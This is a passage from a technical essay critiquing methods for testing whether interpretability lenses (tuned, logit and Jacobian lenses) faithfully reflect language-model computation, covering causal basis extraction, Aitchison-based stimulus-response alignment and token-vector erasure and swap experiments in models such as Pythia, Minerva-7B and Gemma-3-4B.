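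The 0.89 correlation in the main text is for layer 18 only, which is three quarters of the way through the network. Towards the end, the lens and the remaining layers compute nearly the same function, so a direction's influence on the lens will be similar to its influence on the model even if the lens learned nothing interesting. A high correlation at an early layer would be more impressive, because more computation separates the hidden state from the output. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test at every layer of Pythia 410M, and their appendix gives a plot and Spearman correlation for each.

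### Reading the plot

Each corner of the plot has a natural interpretation, but other causes can put a direction there too.

| Influence on the lens | Influence on the model | Natural interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The model uses what the lens reads | The inserted value disturbs both |
| Strong | Weak | The lens relies on a cue that the model ignores | The model has a second copy, or later layers compensate |
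| Weak | Strong | The model uses something the lens doesn't read | The effect comes through other positions |
| Weak | Weak | Neither depends much on the direction | The direction matters only in combination with others |

The strongest evidence against a lens would be directions in the lower right corner, where the lens responds strongly and the model weakly. The topic cue in the Eiffel Tower example would be there, as would the directions that Li and Janson warn about, which only predict what attention will bring to the position in later layers.

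The empty corner in the Pythia 410M plot is therefore good evidence that the tuned lens at layer 18 didn't rely mainly on cues the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show that the lens used none. The search maximizes total influence on the lens, so it may return a vector that combines such a cue with a feature the model does use. Ablating that vector changes the outputs of both the lens and the model, so its point appears in the upper right of the plot.

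A point in the upper right also shows only that both outputs changed a lot. A separate test is needed to tell whether they changed in the same way.

The upper left corner, where the model responds strongly and the lens weakly, counts against a lens in a different way. Later layers might use a direction to decide where to attend or to prepare for a token several words ahead. Neither use requires the direction to favour a particular next token at the current layer, so a lens can ignore such a direction and still have causal fidelity.

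### What a correlation of 0.89 can hide

The Spearman correlation would still be 0.89 if every influence on the model were a hundred times smaller, because a rank correlation depends only on order. Ablating the directions would then change the lens's output a lot but the model's output very little. Readers need the values on both axes of the plot to rule this out.

A rank correlation also gives every direction equal weight, although a lens may depend mostly on a few. Take a hypothetical plot with 1,024 directions, one for each dimension of Pythia 410M. Suppose that the ten directions with the most influence on the lens have the least influence on the model, and that the other 1,014 come in exactly the same order for both. With dᵢ as the difference between a direction's two ranks and n as the number of directions, the correlation is:

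$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10{,}383{,}360}{1024 \times (1024^2 - 1)} \approx 0.94$$

If the ten directions that the lens relies on most moved to the bottom of the ranking, each would drop 1,014 places and each of the others would rise by ten. The lens would fail on all ten, but the correlation would still be higher than the one in the 2023 experiment. Moving the top 19 directions instead would give a correlation of about 0.89.

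This didn't happen in Pythia 410M, where the lower right corner, which those directions would have filled, is empty. That empty corner is stronger evidence for the lens than the correlation is. Anyone who repeats the test should report the influences of the top directions individually, or at least compute the correlation for them separately.

Li and Janson use an ordinary correlation between effect sizes, which they call magnitude correlation. A few directions with large effects can dominate it, so it would fall sharply in the hypothetical example. For the same reason, a lens could score well by matching the model on three or four directions with large effects, even if it matched poorly on hundreds with small effects. The correlation also doesn't measure overall scale, since multiplying all the model's effects by a positive constant leaves it unchanged.

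The weak directions may matter more together than their positions on the plot suggest. If 900 of them each had an influence of 0.002 bits on the model, and the effects added up, the total would be 1.8 bits. Small effects add up this way when the coordinates are uncorrelated, but correlations can make the total larger or smaller. Ablating all the weak directions at once would measure their combined influence. If this changed the model's output a lot but the lens's output very little, the model would be using information that the lens leaves out, even though each direction looked unimportant when ablated alone.

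### The batch and the positions

The search chooses directions that score well on one batch, so they may influence the lens less on new text. Overfitting is probably mild, since the batch has 128 tokens for each of the 1,024 numbers the optimiser adjusts. But neighbouring tokens resemble one another, and a few tokens with huge divergences can dominate an average.

Belrose and colleagues describe sampling texts to measure influence on the model, but don't mention a fresh sample for measuring influence on the lens. If the scores for influence on the lens come from the search batch, they are probably a little too high. That would move points to the right, toward the lower right corner, so this bias can't explain why the corner was empty. It could still change the order of directions with similar scores. Recomputing both influences on the same new texts would remove the doubt.

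Ablating every position at once causes a more serious problem, because it can change the model's output through earlier positions that the lens doesn't read. Suppose the lens reads a French topic cue at the last position of "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", while the model doesn't use the cue there but does use it at "Tower" to look up where the tower is. Ablating the cue at all positions changes the lens's output and also stops the model from predicting Paris, so the direction lands in the upper right corner. The lens then looks faithful, although the model doesn't use the cue where the lens reads it.

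This could have kept some directions out of the lower right corner in the Pythia 410M plot. It may also explain part of the 0.002-bit floor, since small disturbances from many earlier positions can reach the same output. A stricter test would ablate one position at a time and measure the output at that position. A 2,048-token text would then require running the remaining layers 2,048 times for each direction, unless the experimenter samples positions. Li and Janson avoid the problem by using only the hidden state at the last token.

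### Directions that the model uses and the lens misses

Causal basis extraction can't reliably find what a lens leaves out. Once the search has found the directions that affect the lens, every remaining direction has an influence close to zero. Because these influences are nearly equal, the remaining vectors that the optimiser returns depend largely on where each search began.

Suppose 400 dimensions remain, and the model relies heavily on one direction in them, which has an influence of 0.8 bits. In an arbitrary set of 400 orthogonal vectors spanning those dimensions, that direction will usually be spread across many vectors, with an average squared cosine of 1/400. If the hidden states vary equally in all 400 dimensions, the average influence per vector is about 0.8/400, or 0.002 bits, under the small-change approximation. The plot would show hundreds of points with little influence, and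 the strong direction would not be visible.

The hypothetical value happens to equal the floor in Pythia 410M, but this doesn't mean that the model had such a direction. The floor has at least two possible explanations. Ablating any direction may affect the model slightly, or the model may depend strongly on a few directions that the lens doesn't rely on and that are split across several basis vectors. The published plot is consistent with both.

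An experimenter could instead search for the directions that most affect the model's remaining layers, then ablate them in the lens. The definition of influence allows this because it works for any function from hidden states to token probabilities. Any direction that strongly influences the model but only weakly influences the lens would be one that the lens misses. This search takes more compute than searching on the lens, because the optimiser has to compute gradients through every later layer at each step.

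### Tests on other models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full 2023 test on a larger model. The closest is Li and Janson's 2024 experiment on the GPT-2 family, whose largest member has about 1.5 billion parameters. They kept mean ablation and compared effects on the lens with effects on the model. However, they used the decomposition in place of the iterative search, ablated only the last token, and reported magnitude correlation instead of Spearman correlation. They aimed to compare the tuned lens with their own lens. A difference between their values and 0.89 could come from the model, the basis, the ablated positions or the statistic.

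The computation required may be one reason for the gap. Finding a complete basis at every layer of a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 70B, would take 655,360 searches. But it would be easily feasible to run ten searches at one layer, which would give the principal subspace, the directions for which a failure would matter most.

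## Checking that the model's output moves the same way as the lens's

KL divergence measures how far an output has moved, but not which tokens gained or lost probability. Suppose a lens and a model both give "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.3 each. After an ablation, the lens gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.1, while the model gives "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.5. Both divergences are 0.25 bits, so the direction looks equally influential on the lens and the model, even though the ablation shifted their probabilities in opposite directions.

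Belrose and colleagues' second requirement for a lens rules out this case. They call the change in the lens's output the stimulus and the change in the model's output the response. Stimulus-response alignment is the cosine between the two, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

### Subtracting one distribution from another

A cosine needs two vectors, so the change from one distribution to another has to become a vector first. Subtracting probabilities is a poor way to do this. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles a token's probability and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 barely matters, but both differences are 0.01. Belrose and colleagues instead use Aitchison geometry, named after the statistician John Aitchison and designed for data made of proportions, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock. It compares proportions by their ratios, and subtracts distributions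 in log space:

$$\mathbf{p}_1 - \mathbf{p}_2 = \text{softmax}(\log \mathbf{p}_1 - \log \mathbf{p}_2)$$

Subtracting one distribution from another means dividing each probability in the first by its counterpart in the second, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Subtracting a distribution from itself gives the uniform distribution, which serves as zero.

With g as the function that alters the hidden state h at layer ℓ, the stimulus S and the response R are:

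$$S = \text{Lens}(g(h)) - \text{Lens}(h), \qquad R = M_{>\ell}(g(h)) - M_{>\ell}(h)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and an intervention moves the lens's output from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the model's from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.4, 2 and 1 for the lens and 0.71, 2 and 1 for the model, so the probability of "dog" doubles in both. Dividing each set of ratios by its sum gives a stimulus of (0.12, 0.59, 0.29) for the lens and a response of (0.19, 0.54, 0.27) for the model.

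### From two changes to one number

The comparison should ignore uniform shifts in the logits, as the softmax does. The weighted Aitchison inner product achieves this by centring the log changes before it multiplies them:

$$\langle S, R\rangle_w = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{S_i}{g_w(S)} \log\frac{R_i}{g_w(R)}, \qquad \log g_w(S) = \sum_i w_i \log S_i$$

The weights w are positive and sum to one. Belrose and colleagues use the model's output probabilities before the intervention as the weights, which are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the example. The weighted mean of the log changes is −0.503 for the lens and −0.097 for the model. Subtracting each mean from its own set of log changes gives the centred values.

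| | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log change in the lens | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Same, centred | −0.414 | 1.196 | 0.503 |
| Log change in the model | −0.336 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Same, centred | −0.240 | 0.790 | 0.097 |

Multiplying the centred values for each token by each other and by the weight, then adding up, gives an inner product of 0.263. The length of a change is the square root of its inner product with itself, 0.657 for the stimulus and 0.407 for the response. Dividing by both lengths gives the alignment:

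$$\text{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\langle S,R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w} = \frac{0.263}{0.657 \times 0.407} \approx 0.98$$

If the model had gone to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead, halving "dog" while the lens doubled it, the alignment would be about −0.95.

The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of log changes, with each token counted in proportion to its weight.

The inner product can also be written as a sum over pairs of parts, which is easier to picture. In the unweighted version, given by Hron, Egozcue and colleagues (2018), each term multiplies the log-ratio of a pair in one composition by the log-ratio of the same pair in the other. With weights, each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. The measure therefore reflects whether the odds between each pair of tokens shifted the same way in the lens and in the model. In the first example, the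 pair "dog" and "cat" contributes 88% of the inner product.

### What the weights do

Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given position. Suppose an intervention adds noise of about 0.1 to the log probabilities of these unlikely tokens, independently in the lens and in the model. Without weights, the noise adds about 50,000 × 0.1², or 500, to the squared length of each change, while the likely tokens add about 1. The alignment would be close to zero however well the lens and the model agreed on the likely tokens. If the unlikely tokens together hold 1% of the probability, weighting each token by its probability reduces the noise's contribution to about 0.01 × 0.1², or 0.0001.

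The weighted inner product comes from Egozcue and Pawlowsky-Glahn (2016), *Changing the Reference Measure in the Simplex and Its Weighting Effects*. They wanted to stop unreliable or less relevant parts of a composition from dominating an analysis without deleting them. In their example of Catalan election results, abstention gets a weight of 0.1 and each main party gets 1, because abstainers are too mixed a group to treat like a party's voters. They show that as a part's weight shrinks, the geometry approaches that of the composition without that part.

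A token that had almost no probability in the model's output before the intervention therefore gets almost no weight in the alignment, even if the intervention makes it likely. Suppose the lens and the model both start at 0.9 for "Paris", 0.0999 for "London" and 0.0001 for "Le". The intervention moves the lens to (0.84, 0.1599, 0.0001) and the model to (0.42, 0.08, 0.5), since the model now starts a French sentence half of the time. The odds of "London" against "Paris" rise by the same factor in both, and the alignment is 0.87, although the model's main change, the rise in "Le", does not appear in the lens.

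Taking the weights from the average of the model's outputs before and after the intervention would lower that score to 0.05. *Changing reference measure in Bayes spaces with applications to functional data analysis* (2019) recommends choosing weights that emphasise whatever matters most for the purpose of the analysis. Weights from the unaltered output suit a study of how the model ranks its existing candidates, but a study of whether a lens can predict new behaviour needs weights that include the tokens the intervention makes likely.

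### Why both tests are needed

Dividing by the lengths removes information about the size of the changes, so a lens could get a nearly perfect alignment on directions that the model hardly uses. Suppose the model's log changes in the first example were a hundred times smaller, so that its output went from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.6983, 0.2016, 0.1001). The alignment would still be 0.98, but the divergence would fall from 0.14 bits to about 0.00001 bits.

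The cosine in the alignment test ignores the length of the response, which the 2023 test of influence approximately measures. Because the weights are the model's own unaltered probabilities, the squared length equals the variance of the logit shifts, which is about twice the KL divergence when the change is small.

Dividing the inner product of the stimulus and response by the squared length of the stimulus gives the slope of the model's log changes against the lens's, which reflects both the direction and the size of the response. The slope is 0.61 in the first example, 0.006 for the very small response and −0.47 when the model halves the probability of "dog". Belrose and colleagues don't report it, but it can be computed from the quantities already needed for the cosine.

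In practice, how far a lens readout moves is a poor guide to how far the model's answer will move. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer open model, to study how it handles a quantity it has to infer, such as the language of a passage. Three of the model's components shifted the lens readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

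An intervention can also change a model's answers a lot without changing them in the way the swapped information implies. Mazaheri guards against this by predicting the exact wrong answer. Each prompt contains a passage and a table that assigns a symbol to each language, and the model has to give the symbol for the passage's language. He replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from a donor prompt whose passage is in another language. If the model uses the donor's language, it should look that language up in the original prompt's table and give a symbol that the donor prompt doesn't contain.

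The score is how often the model gives that symbol, minus the average rate for the other wrong symbols. If an intervention only scrambles the answer, the model picks each of the four candidates a quarter of the time and the score is zero. Comparing with the unaltered run instead would have given scrambling a score of 0.25, and Mazaheri reports that this mistake produced six confident false positives in one of his runs. With the corrected score, swaps had no detectable effect up to layer 33 and an effect of 0.113 at layer 36. In later layers, the swap increasingly broke the task instead of substituting one language for another.

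The result also depends on how the change in the lens's output is measured. Mazaheri's main measure is a concept's percentile rank among the 248,320 items in the vocabulary, so a climb from 25th place to first adds only 0.0001. By this measure, swapping the hidden state at layer 39 moved the concept 1.1 to 2.7 times as much as the most effective swap below the window where the transfer takes place, and the uncertainty intervals were consistent with no difference. On a logarithmic scale of rank, the layer 39 swap moved the concept 25 to 38 times as much. Aitchison similarity uses log-ratios, so it doesn't flatten differences near the top of the ranking in this way.

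### The experiment on Pythia 160M

Belrose and colleagues measured alignment in Pythia 160M, a model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. At each layer, they applied resampling ablation to the principal subspace of a lens, which is the span of its top ten directions from causal basis extraction.

They passed each altered hidden state both to the lens and to the remaining layers, then computed the cosine between the change in the lens's output (the stimulus) and the change in the model's output (the response). They altered one token position at a time and averaged the cosines over positions. This avoids the problem with their influence test, which ablated every position at once.

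If the ten new coordinates come from a text about London, they may carry evidence for British place names. The test is whether the lens's output and the model's output both shift towards those names. Mean ablation would mostly weaken the current prediction, which leaves less to compare.

Average alignment rose with depth for both lenses, which Belrose and colleagues call unsurprising. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and they take this as support for their second requirement.

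### Why alignment rises with depth

After the last layer, the logit lens and the rest of the model are the same function, so stimulus and response are identical and their alignment must be 1. A tuned lens with a perfect translator would also reach 1 there. Belrose and colleagues left the final transformer layer out of their Pythia lenses, so one layer earlier the lens and the model can still differ.

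Alignment would rise towards that point even if nothing about the lens improved. A change to the residual stream at layer ℓ stays there unless later layers cancel it, and the unembedding matrix W_U eventually reads it just as the logit lens did. The response is therefore roughly the stimulus plus whatever the later layers add in reaction. Suppose each remaining layer adds a change that is unrelated to the stimulus and has a fifth of its squared length. With n layers to go, and leaving normalisation aside, the alignment is:

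$$\text{sim} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.2\,n}}$$

This gives 0.58 with ten layers left, 0.71 with five, 0.91 with one and 1 with none. The curve rises smoothly only because fewer layers remain to add something else.

The logit lens should show some positive alignment even for an arbitrary subspace, because part of any change passes directly to the output. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that a lens reads what the model uses. Comparing two lenses at the same layer is more informative, since the remaining layers are the same for both.

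### Two differences in one comparison

The tuned lens scored higher than the logit lens at every layer, but the comparison changed both the intervention and the readout. For each lens, Belrose and colleagues resampled that lens's principal subspace and measured the stimulus with the same lens.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Separating the two causes takes four measurements at each layer.

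| Resampled subspace | Stimulus from the logit lens | Stimulus from the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens's | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Tuned lens's | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The 2023 comparison corresponds to the top left and bottom right cells, 0.50 and 0.60. In this table, most of the gap between them comes from the choice of subspace, and the tuned lens is barely better than the logit lens at showing what a given intervention does. If the 0.52 and the 0.58 were swapped, the published comparison would be the same, but the readout would explain most of the gap.

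The tuned lens may translate a given change into the right tokens more accurately, because its translator corrects for the drift between layers. Or the model may depend more on the tuned lens's principal subspace. If the logit lens's subspace contains directions that later layers hardly use, the model's response will consist largely of small side effects, and its cosine with any stimulus will be low.

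Principal angles are an easy way to check how much the subspaces differ. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which compares methods for finding the directions a network uses, measures these angles between subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors at right angles to all the earlier pairs. If all ten angles between the two lenses' subspaces were small, the interventions would be nearly the same and the comparison would mostly compare the readouts. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and the squared cosines of their principal angles average 10/768, or 0.013.

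A more direct test would use one subspace per layer for both lenses, resample it from the same other input, and run the model once. The altered hidden state and the response would then be identical for both lenses, so only the readout could explain a difference in alignment. Comparing the lenses token by token would also remove much of the noise from the random choice of input.

The shared subspace could be the span of both lenses' principal subspaces, which has at most 20 dimensions and treats the two lenses equally. It should not come from one lens alone, since that might favour that lens. Another option is to use the directions that most influence the model's remaining layers. This would test how well each lens shows what influences the model, but it might miss cues that only a lens uses. Finding those cues still requires testing each lens's own directions, so a shared subspace adds to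 the 2023 design but can't replace it.

### Effects that cancel or hide in an average

An average alignment of 0.5 could mean that every token scored 0.5, or that three quarters scored 1 and a quarter scored −1. In the second case, the lens's output would move in exactly the opposite direction to the model's on a quarter of tokens. Publishing the distribution of cosines, or at least the share below zero, would help anyone using the lens to monitor a model distinguish these cases.

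The average also weights every position equally, even where the intervention changed little. Suppose that at 90 of 100 positions, resampling hardly affects either output, and the cosine is mostly noise and averages zero. At the other ten, the changes are large and the cosine is 0.9. The average is 0.09, which makes the lens look useless. Summing the inner products and squared lengths over all positions before dividing would give a value near 0.9, because large changes would count for more.

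Swapping ten directions together can also make the lens look more aligned with the model than it is. Suppose the principal subspace contains both the French topic cue from the Eiffel Tower example, which the model ignores, and a direction for the country, which the model uses. Swapping in values from an input about London replaces both. The lens's output shifts towards London mainly because of the cue, and the model's shifts because of the country, so the two look aligned. Resampling only the cue would change the lens's output but not the model's. Belrose and colleagues tested the basis vectors one at a time for influence but not for alignment, so they could have missed a cue like this in their Pythia 160M result.

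### Intermediate steps

Alignment compares a lens with the model's final output, so a lens that shows intermediate steps is at a disadvantage. In the example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". Suppose a lens outputs "Mars" at a middle layer, and the experimenter swaps in the corresponding directions from a prompt about Neptune. The lens's output changes from "Mars" to "Neptune", while the model's answer changes from "red" to "blue".

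This is what should happen if the lens correctly decodes a step that the model uses. But "Mars" and "Neptune" were unlikely as final answers, so they get almost no weight, and the alignment depends on the swap's incidental effect on "red" and "blue" in the lens's output. It could easily be near zero, while a lens whose output changed from "red" to "blue" without ever showing the planet would score close to 1.

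Barez and colleagues criticise the tuned lens because it is built to show what the model is likely to predict and may obscure what the model is computing at that layer. This design could partly explain its advantage over the logit lens on Pythia 160M, since a lens scores higher on the alignment measure when it shows what the model is likely to predict. To test a lens that reads out "Mars", an experimenter has to intervene on the direction for "Mars" itself and work out in advance which answer should change.

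## Testing the direction of a single named token

Testing whether a model uses one word that a lens shows, such as "Mars", requires only the word's token vector (the direction that raises the word's score in the readout) and a way to intervene on it. The test doesn't need a full basis of lens directions.

### Deriving the token vector

Let u_t be the unembedding vector of token t, meaning the part of W_U that produces its logit. Leaving normalisation aside, each lens multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix B and takes the inner product of the result with u_t. Moving the matrix to the other side gives the token vector:

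$$\langle Bh, u_t\rangle = \langle h, B^\top u_t\rangle, \qquad v_t = B^\top u_t$$

| Lens | Matrix B | Token vector |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity | u_t |
| Tuned lens | The translator's matrix A | Aᵀu_t |
| Jacobian lens | The average Jacobian J | Jᵀu_t |

The translator's constant b adds the same amount to a token's score for every hidden state, so it doesn't affect the token's direction. J averages derivatives over many texts, including effects on later positions as well as the current one. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe J as a first-order estimate of how a change in the hidden state affects future readouts, and find that J mostly reflects the near future and a sparse set of concepts.

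The choice of lens can change the vector a lot. Suppose u_t is (1, 0), and later layers on average keep the hidden state but add three times its second coordinate to its first. Then:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top u_t = (1, 3)$$

Erasing the logit lens's vector, (1, 0), leaves the second coordinate in place, which later layers will still turn into the word. The cosine between the two lenses' vectors for the word is 0.32. *MicroLens* measured the same cosine for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer open model from Google. The average was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

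### Erasing one token or swapping two

The simplest intervention projects the token vector out of the hidden state. This is zero ablation along that vector, so it also removes any constant component the model relies on.

A swap replaces one concept with another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the two token vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and computes how much of each the hidden state contains. It then exchanges the two amounts:

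$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which gives the coefficients of the combination of v_s and v_t closest to h, and σ swaps the two entries of c. The component of h orthogonal to both vectors does not change.

For example, let v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8), and let h = 2v_s + 0.5v_t = (2.3, 0.4). Swapping the coefficients gives 0.5v_s + 2v_t = (1.7, 1.6). This changes the inner product with v_s from 2.30 to 1.70 and the inner product with v_t from 1.70 to 2.30.

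Projecting out v_s instead leaves (0, 0.4), and the inner product with v_t falls from 1.70 to 0.32. Erasing one token's direction therefore also reduces the inner product with a similar token's direction, which matters when the two tokens are rival answers such as "London" and "Paris". A researcher can avoid this by erasing only the part of v_s at right angles to v_t. In the example, this keeps the inner product with v_t at 1.70 but only reduces the inner product with v_s from 2.30 to 1.02.

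*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added words' Jacobian vectors about halfway through 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, the added word became the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tried. Those vectors can drive the output, but the experiment doesn't show that the models depend on them when nothing is added, which is what removing them would test.

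### Planted falsehoods in Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested whether erasing a false word's direction would bring back the true word. They used Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained mainly on Italian and English, and contradicted each of 25 facts in five ways. For example, they asked the model how many people live in London, the capital of France.

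The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. On 25 of those, the Jacobian lens still ranked the true token in its top ten somewhere in layers 19–29. For these 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà projected out the false token's Jacobian vector at every position in those layers and had the model answer again. They repeated this with three other directions.

| Erased direction | Corrected answers | Changed answers | Grading |
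|---|---|---|---|
| False token | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 | Two people |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 | Two people |
| Unrelated token | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 | Automatic check |
| True token | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 | Automatic check |

Of the other 14 answers in the first row, five were partly corrected, six were no better and three were worse. In those three, the model stopped answering a question it had previously answered wrongly but informatively.

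The false token's vector did better than the random direction on all 11 prompts where their results differed. If the choice of direction made no difference, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (½)¹¹, or about 0.001. But the published results by fact show that four of the 11 corrections concern the same fact, that the kidneys, not the liver, filter blood. Counting each fact once leaves eight corrections to none, which raises the probability to about 0.008. This is weaker evidence, but the effect is still unlikely to be due to chance.

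It also comes mostly from prompts that presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, as in the London example. These made up 18 of the 25 cases. The other four framings, such as citing an invented source, accounted for the remaining seven.

The graders didn't know which direction had been erased. They agreed on whether an answer was corrected in 84% of the false-token cases. One first counted 13 corrections and the other 11, and they then settled their differences. On a five-level scale they agreed only 68% of the time, so the numbers of partly corrected and worse answers are less reliable. Davide and Collovà used human graders because their automatic check looks for the true word in the answer, and so can count an answer as corrected when it is still false or has become worse.

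### What the erasure did to the answer

The true-token row is a weaker control than it looks. Removing the vector for "Paris" was very unlikely to make the model say "Paris", so we should expect zero corrections. Davide and Collovà argue that this row shows that disturbance alone doesn't fix answers, but removing the true token's vector changed only 12 answers, compared with 22 for the false token.

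Erasing a token's vector also usually suppressed the word. On 116 prompts that the model already answered correctly, erasing the true token's vector left the correct answer in only 17 responses, while erasing a random direction left it in 113. The model usually still built the right sentence but failed to produce the name. For example, one response attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

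This suggests a modest explanation for the 11 corrections. The erasure covered the position where the model outputs its answer and continued to layer 29 of 32, where a token vector may be close to the direction that makes the model output that token. Erasing "London" there may simply prevent the model from outputting "London", so that it outputs the next candidate, "Paris", instead. In that case, the true answer must already have ranked just behind the false one, but the model need not have been reasoning from the false one at layer 19. Erasing the vector only where the false name appears in the question would help to distinguish these explanations.

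The comparison between lenses fits this explanation. The Jacobian lens found the true token on 25 of the 29 wrong answers and the logit lens on 21, a difference too small to establish with so few prompts (p = 0.125). On the automatic check, erasing with the Jacobian vectors restored the true word in 13 cases and erasing with the logit lens's vectors did so in 12, with nine identical outputs. Davide and Collovà conclude that the Jacobian lens helps to find a suppressed truth but isn't needed to remove the falsehood. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 100 text sequences instead of the usual 1,000, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

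### The probe that changed nothing

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, against 50% for guessing, but erasing its direction changed only three of the 25 answers and corrected none. They take this as proof that information can be decodable without causally affecting what the model says.

However, they erased the probe's direction in layers 19–29, to match the other tests, and probe accuracy there is only about 61%. They did not erase it at layer 10, where probe accuracy is 77%. The model could have used the information at layer 10 and passed the result on in another form before layer 19.

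The probe also differs from a token vector in that it detects whether a premise is false, not which name would make it true. Erasing that signal would probably not make the model correct the premise, even if the model used it. The experiment therefore shows only that this direction had little effect in the later layers on these prompts, not that decoding and control are separate in general.

### Two-step questions in Gemma-3-4B

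*MicroLens* edits one position at one layer, so it can test where the model uses a word. Its main questions require an intermediate step, as in "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The experiment kept only the questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere.

The Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words at the city's name from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens did so from layer 22. To test whether the model used the state to answer, the experimenters replaced "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" and counted a success only if the answer changed to "Sacramento".

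| Edit | US questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city's name, Jacobian vectors | 92% | 98% |
| State or country at the city's name, logit lens vectors | 38% | 25% |
| City itself, such as Dallas for Oakland | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

The US figure in the first row comes from 40 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 82–100%. Random edits never succeeded. Copying the whole hidden state at the city's name from a prompt about another city did no better than the Jacobian swap, so two token vectors were enough to carry the information the model needed.

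These swaps were stronger than the exact exchange described earlier. Each swap removed the old word's component from the hidden state and added four times that amount along the new word's vector. Success at this strength shows that the model can use the hidden state at the city's name, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the amount normally there.

The lens also showed "Texas" at the last token, from about layer 23, but swapping in another state there rarely produced that state's capital. In the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead. *MicroLens* concludes that the state is readable at the last token but not used there. That is probably right for most questions, but a strong edit at the last token also makes the model more likely to output the new state's name, which could hide a weaker effect on the choice of capital.

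On the world questions, swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer 98% of the time, so the answer depended on the country. Readouts alone would have been misleading here too, because the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggests that the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

The position of the edit also helps explain why the choice of lens mattered here but not in Minerva. In a separate test, *MicroLens* added a new answer's vector at the last token. The logit lens's vector made that answer the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8, but the Jacobian vector did so only from layers 22–30. The logit lens's vector is better at making the current position produce a word, while the Jacobian vector is better at changing what later positions read. Davide and Collovà erased vectors at the answer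 position in late layers, where either vector can block a word.

### Ruling out a hidden answer

A swap can succeed for the wrong reason if the intermediate word's vector already contains part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant" in a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The answer might have changed because the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6".

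To test whether swapping the intermediate word worked by inserting the answer, researchers swapped intermediate words and answers separately, over different ranges of layers. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

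A model can use a word for one task and not for another, so researchers should specify the task when reporting whether a model uses a word. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" in every task they tried. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

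### Planning a test and reading a null result

Before editing a token vector, it helps to find where any edit could work. One way is to copy the whole hidden state, one layer at a time, from a prompt that differs only in the relevant name. In country–capital prompts, *MicroLens* found that copying the country's hidden state changed the answer up to about layer 21 but had no effect in later layers, because the information had already passed to later positions. An edit should come before that point, at a position where the lens shows the word. If the question concerns an intermediate step, the edit should also avoid the answer position, where it could just block or force a word in the output.

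Some architectures need edits over more of the forward pass. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times. Each loop tended to rebuild the original content, so an ablation had to continue through all the remaining loops.

After a swap, researchers should measure the answer they predicted in advance, such as "Sacramento". After an ablation, the change in the answer's log-probability can reveal effects too small to change the top-ranked word. If answers are free text, graders should not know which direction was erased.

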